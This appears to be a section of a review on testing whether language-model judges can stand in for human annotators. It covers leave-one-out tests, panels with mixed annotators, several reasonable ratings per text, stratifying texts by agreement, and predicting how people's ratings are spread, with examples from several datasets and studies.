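The models passed 16 of 18 tests on restaurant reviews and climate articles, where the task is mostly to report what a text contains. On the first four datasets, where the task is to judge how good a text is, they passed 4 of 24. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped, and two models then passed on SummEval.

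No model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt, but that dataset is a weak test. It has only about two annotators per comparison, so removing one usually leaves a single person's judgment as the standard.

The allowance had a large effect on the real data too. With allowances below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset except CEBaB-S. Above 0.3, almost every model passed on every dataset except SummEval. Researchers therefore need to justify the allowance before they see the results. The allowance is largest when the model is compared with experts, because experts cost the most, although a developer may also have the most to lose by replacing them with something worse.

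Ties can also let a poor judge pass. On SummEval's question about factual consistency, the majority of people gave the top score, 5, for 89% of summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral, a small model that gave mostly 5s, did pass on this question, although its scores across all of SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rarer labels.

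They also prove that a judge gets a perfect average share if it always predicts the majority label, or the mean for numerical ratings. It does at least as well as every individual because each person sometimes departs from the consensus. A judge therefore scores well by being close to typical opinion, and gains nothing by showing that people were divided.

### When different people rate different texts

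The original test needs each annotator to label dozens of texts that others have also labelled, but crowd workers often rate only a few each. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected could not meet this kind of requirement, and developed a version that can be run without knowing who gave which rating.

Their software draws a random sample of texts and three human ratings for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the model's, calculates alpha again, and repeats this with new samples. The judge passes if the mixed panels agree almost as well as the all-human ones. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by a tenth, so if the all-human panels have an alpha of 0.30, the mixed panels may fall to 0.23.

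Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

On MultiPref, replacing one annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. The model was evidently closer to the annotators' shared view than a typical annotator. That is useful for ranking chatbots, but a researcher who wants to study differences of opinion would lose some of them. For such studies, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which a judge also fails if it raises agreement too much.

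When people hardly agree, passing the test means little, because any replacement is about as good as any other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the human annotators fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

The safety ratings in DICES-350 are just at that limit. Four models passed the test on them when the human ratings came from the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latine raters, who also stood out in the earlier analysis of these ratings. So a judge that is an acceptable substitute for a random member of the pool may still be a poor substitute for a group with a distinct view.

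### Texts with more than one reasonable rating

Both tests compare labels that people had to choose from a list. A person who thinks a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic must still pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this forced choice. They compare it with response sets, in which people tick every rating they consider reasonable.

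Forced choice causes trouble when people and models settle their doubts differently. Suppose a website wants to hide every comment that people could reasonably call toxic, and has to choose between two judges:

| Comments | Ratings people consider reasonable | What people choose if forced | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 25, not toxic for 5 |
| 20 | Either | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
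| 50 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Judge A matches the forced choices 80% of the time and judge B 95%, so the website would pick B. But A would make the right decision about all 100 comments, and B about only 75. If the website had wanted to hide only comments that nobody could defend, B would have been the right choice. The validation has to resolve doubtful cases the same way as the policy.

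In a test with five commercial models and a collection of online comments, the usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine models and eleven tasks, and reports that judges selected by the usual methods performed up to 31% worse.

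Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in human labels: different readings of the task, lapses of attention, and the way people pick one option when several seem reasonable. A developer who knew the rates of the second and third could infer people's readings from their forced choices, but ordinary datasets do not contain those rates. The calculation also assumes that everybody makes errors at the same rate, which is doubtful given how much crowd workers differ in care. Asking annotators for response sets, meaning all the options they consider reasonable, on even a modest sample of texts would be safer than guessing the rates.

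A "maybe" option can supply the same information if the instructions tell people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Collecting more forced choices cannot, because if everyone finds both answers reasonable but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, even a hundred annotators will look unanimous.

### Averages that hide where a judge fails

A single agreement score can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose two people give opposite answers to half of a set of yes-or-no questions. They agree with each other 50% of the time, and a coin flip would agree with each of them 50% of the time on average, so the coin would score as well as a person.

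Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore recommend grouping texts by how much people agreed on them. They did this for sentence pairs from MNLI, the collection that also supplied part of ChaosNLI. Five people had labelled each pair, and the researchers used the most common of 20 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet as the model's label.

| Sentence pairs | Share of all pairs | Alpha among the five people | Alpha between the people's majority and the model's |
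|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The first row suggests that the model is as reliable as a person, but the second shows that it made mistakes on pairs that all five people found clear. Those mistakes matter more than the others because differences of opinion can't explain them.

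The second row puts the model at a disadvantage because the people's alpha is 1.00 only because the researchers selected pairs on which the annotators agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with some of those labels. The last two rows favor the model because its alpha comes from comparing two majorities, which vary less than the individual labels used to calculate the people's alpha. Comparing the model and a left-out person with the same remaining annotators, as Calderon and colleagues do, would solve both problems. A developer could combine the two methods by running the leave-one-out comparison separately on clear and disputed texts.

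### Whether models disagree about the same texts as people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that, on political science tasks, models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. This makes the models' disagreements less worrying. The researchers took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers labelled the texts from the same written instructions. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have joined in.

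Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. When the researchers were divided over a text, the models also disagreed more, both with the researchers and among themselves. Crowd workers also had more trouble with these texts, but they agreed with the researchers much less than the models did. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models.

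Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguous texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, and that a human label should not automatically be treated as correct when a model disagrees with it. GPT-5.5 was one of the 13 models and also helped draft the instructions. This could bias the results, because instructions written with a model's help may be easier for models to follow. But the main findings also held for three studies with original, more detailed instructions.

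Similar rates of agreement do not show that people and models make the same judgments for the same reasons. All 13 models could agree on a text and all misread it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the texts on which models disagree. They also suggest having people label a small random sample at the start, which could catch errors that the models share.

A judge that has to predict how people will divide can use disagreement among models to identify texts that are likely to be contested, but not to tell whether people would split 60 to 40 or 80 to 20. Even the panel of 32 models conveyed the size of the split poorly.

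### Judges that predict a distribution

A model judge can report a distribution, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", instead of a single label. Language models already produce something similar, because they calculate a probability for each possible next token before writing one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to a rating of 4, 35% to a 3 and 25% to a 2. The usual method records the most probable rating, 4, while the mean of the distribution is 3.15. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean consistently gave better results than the most probable rating.

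Their finding shows that the probabilities contain useful information about quality, but not that they match the spread of human opinion. A model's probabilities may be spread out for a text people agree on, or concentrated for one they disagree on.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment, using 27 emotions and "neutral". Four fairly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each labelled every comment 40 times with varying amounts of randomness. The researchers treated each model's 40 answers as that model's distribution of labels for the comment.

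They measured the gap between the human and model distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. If people split evenly between two emotions and a model always picks the same one, the divergence is 0.31. The four models' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.59. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on people's labels for comments in the same collection, averaged 0.30.

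Even a perfect prediction would not have scored 0, because so few people labelled each comment. A panel of three cannot split evenly between two emotions, so if the population does, the correct 50–50 prediction would diverge from such panels by about 0.09 on average. That is too little to explain the models' results. They also did badly on comments where everyone chose the same emotion, with divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Part of their problem was therefore choosing the wrong emotion, rather than misjudging how divided people were.

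How widely a model's answers varied was also a poor guide to how widely people's labels varied, with a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. This does not necessarily contradict Nakamura and colleagues, who compared different models with one another on yes-or-no questions. Repeated answers from one model vary for different reasons than answers from people with different experiences.

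Models were fairly good at predicting what share of people would see gratitude or love, which writers often express in obvious words, but much worse with approval and realisation, which readers have to infer from context. Adjusting the models' distributions to fit a sample of human labels reduced the divergence by up to 14%, but none of the models performed as well as RoBERTa. A developer who wants a realistic distribution should therefore train the judge on individual human labels, as jury learning does, instead of relying on a general model's own uncertainty.

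### Checking predicted shares with few labels per text

A developer can test such a judge without collecting dozens of labels for every text. Five labels are too few to show how divided people are about one text, but the developer can check the judge's predictions over many texts together.

The UPHELD dataset, which Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) present in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, would suit this kind of check. Professional writers composed conversations on everyday matters such as choosing a phone or following a recipe, and models proposed their own version of each next turn. Five people rated how similar each proposed turn was to the writer's in content and style, and judged whether the proposed turn was reasonable. The data contain 30,715 sets of five labels. No annotator labelled more than 2,000 turns, so at least 77 people took part.

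Suppose a judge predicts for 500 of these turns that 80% of people will call them reasonable. If the judge is right, about 2,000 of the 2,500 human labels on those turns should be "reasonable". If only 1,500 are, the judge is too optimistic. The five labels on any one turn are too few to show this.

A judge could pass this check by predicting the overall average for every turn, so the developer should also score each prediction by its squared distance from individual labels, counting "reasonable" as 1 and "unreasonable" as 0. If the true share is 70%, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.30 for a prediction of 1. Averaged over many turns, this score favours a judge that can predict which replies people will disagree about.

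Subasic and colleagues found that single model judges were unreliable on UPHELD. Combining several evaluation signals, with weights learned from the human labels, improved the correlation with people's ratings by about 30%. A combined judge could achieve this without predicting disagreement any better. The squared-error score would test whether it also predicts disagreement better, even with one human label per turn, provided that many different people supply the labels.
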